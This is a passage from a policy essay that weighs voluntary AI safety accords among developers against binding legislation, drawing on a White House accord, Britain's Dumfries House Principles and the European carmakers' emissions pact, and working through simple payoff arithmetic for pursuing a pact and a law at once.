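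Congress was already stuck, although this looks like a case of an accord forestalling legislation. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Johnson told reporters that an earlier House report on AI was out of date and that consensus was "elusive", but he might have said the same without an accord.

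Trump's opposition may also explain why the accord is so weak. If he vetoed a bill, supporters would need two thirds of each chamber to override him, so a successful campaign would cost much more. In the example above, raising the campaign's cost from 12 to 36 would reduce the smallest sufficient offer from 7 units to 1.

The administration has since sent mixed signals. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House is weighing whether to give the accord legal force. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October. That gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers, partly on "model control and accountability". But Stan notes that, by the White House's account,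 the task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

By early December, the accord had not brought a federal law any closer, though it may not have delayed one much either. The Democrats will lead the new Congress that meets in January. LaCasse reports that industry figures have begun to pitch their proposals, including Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who wants a standalone AI regulator. If members of Congress who had been willing to vote for a bill start citing the accord as a reason to wait, that would be much better evidence that it is forestalling legislation than anything that has happened so far.

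### Britain's principles

In September 2026 King Charles gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, published the ten Dumfries House Principles on 4 December. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) lists some of them: AI is an essential engine of human progress, prudence at the frontier is common sense, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and people should share its benefits and burdens fairly.

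It is unclear who has promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse calls companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signatories, but Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that there is no list of signatories. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), participants from these companies contributed to the principles, which do not aim "to prescribe a regulatory system". The principles also do little to prepare for one, because evaluators can't test a model for prudence, and legislators would have to decide what the word requires before putting it in a statute. Hassabis praised the principles for looking "beyond regulation", though he has also called for compulsory tests.

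*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also wants international principles to come before a dedicated AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office promises to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

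Burnham has some reason to seek an international compact before a British law. Britain is a small part of most developers' market, so a strict British law might persuade them to launch elsewhere first, while an agreement among the G20 would leave them few other places to launch. But his party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and a second delay makes the threat of a law less believable. He could keep the threat believable by publishing a draft bill now, with a date on which he would introduce it if the compact failed.

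### Terms that lead to a law

A pact among European carmakers did lead to a law. In 1998 their association promised that the average new car would emit no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter less than in 1995. The European Commission held off legislating but threatened to do so if they failed. The carmakers met an interim target for 2003. But new cars in the EU still averaged 163 grams in 2004, and in 2007 the Commission concluded that the industry would miss the final target. A law followed in 2009, with fines for any carmaker that missed its share of a 130-gram average by 2015. The industry beat that target comfortably in official tests, though cars on the road emitted more.

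| Term | Carmakers' pact | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| End date | 2008 | None |
| Open records | Average emissions, published every year | No known duty to publish audit results |
| Pledge to support codification | None, but the Commission threatened a law | Codifying the measures "may" eventually make sense |
| Signal that it is stalling | Yearly figures and an interim target | Deadlines in December and January, with no stated consequences |

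The pact gave officials a number to put into law and years of data showing that promises weren't enough. But eleven years passed between the pact and the law, which would be far too long for AI.

A pact between AI companies could expire after a year or two, or when a suitable law takes effect if that comes sooner. A chance of renewal largely removes the temptation to cheat in the final month. With the original monthly payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, a one-in-six chance of a 12-month renewal is enough to deter cheating, if rivals would detect it within a month and then refuse to renew. An independent agency should decide on renewal, because members would be tempted to renew a comfortable pact forever.

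Open records make it cheaper to campaign for a law. If the members published their test results, false alarms and compliance costs, campaigners wouldn't have to gather this evidence themselves. If the cost of a campaign fell from 12 to 6, the smallest offer that prevents one would rise from 7 units to 8.5. The records would also show when restraint was slipping from 7 units to 3. Members could leave out details that would help an attacker or a competitor.

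Members should also pledge to support a bill that makes the pact's terms compulsory for everyone, and not to cite the pact as a reason to reject a stricter bill. A court would be unlikely to enforce a promise to lobby, but journalists could compare the promise with the companies' lobbying reports. If the bill also preempts state laws, Congress could make that part temporary. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House draft from June that would have made preemption temporary.

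Finally, the pact needs a signal that it is stalling and an automatic consequence when it does. The signal could be that no bill containing its terms has reached a committee vote within a year, or that an evaluator has found members doing less than they promised. Members could pay a deposit at the start and forfeit it to an independent testing body if either happens. Two dates already set for the White House accord could serve as similar signals. Congress would have good reason to stop waiting if the companies have no minimum standards for their controls by 31 January, or if the task force proposes nothing enforceable by 12 February.

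### When to pursue both at once

A company can pursue both routes at once. Suppose each unit of restraint is worth 4 a year to the public, and a law requiring 10 units would take two years to pass. Without a pact, the law has a 60% chance of passing. Over ten years, seeking only the law would bring the public an average benefit of 0.6 × 8 × 40 = 192.

Now suppose the companies also make a pact that provides 7 units for the first two years and decays to 3 if no law replaces it. If *c* is the law's chance of passing alongside the pact, the average benefit is

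56 + 320*c* + 96(1 − *c*).

The 56 comes from the pact's first two years, the 320 from eight years of the law, and the 96 from eight years of the decayed pact. The campaign costs the same either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Pursuing both is better as long as *c* is more than about 18%, so the pact would do more harm than good only if it drastically reduced the law's chances. If the pact decayed to nothing, that threshold would rise to about 43%. The case for doing both is stronger if the worst danger could arrive in the first two years, as Amodei fears.

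This reasoning works best for restraints that companies can lawfully adopt now and legislators can already describe, such as sharing incident reports. Members could start exchanging reports immediately while asking Congress to require the same of companies that would rather not disclose incidents.

A pact should come first when nobody yet knows how to write the rule. This applies to shared tests, because a statute that required an unreliable test could be hard to correct. Hassabis's July proposal followed this order.

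A law, or at least legal permission, should come first when the pact would probably be an illegal cartel, as with a common limit on the speed of progress. It should also come first when the companies most likely to cause harm refuse to join, or when an accident has given legislators a brief chance to act and the companies are offering only general principles.

Even then, a company can act alone while it seeks the law. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model in AI development needs no agreement with rivals, and it gives legislators some evidence of the burden that the longer, legally required wait Amodei wants would impose.
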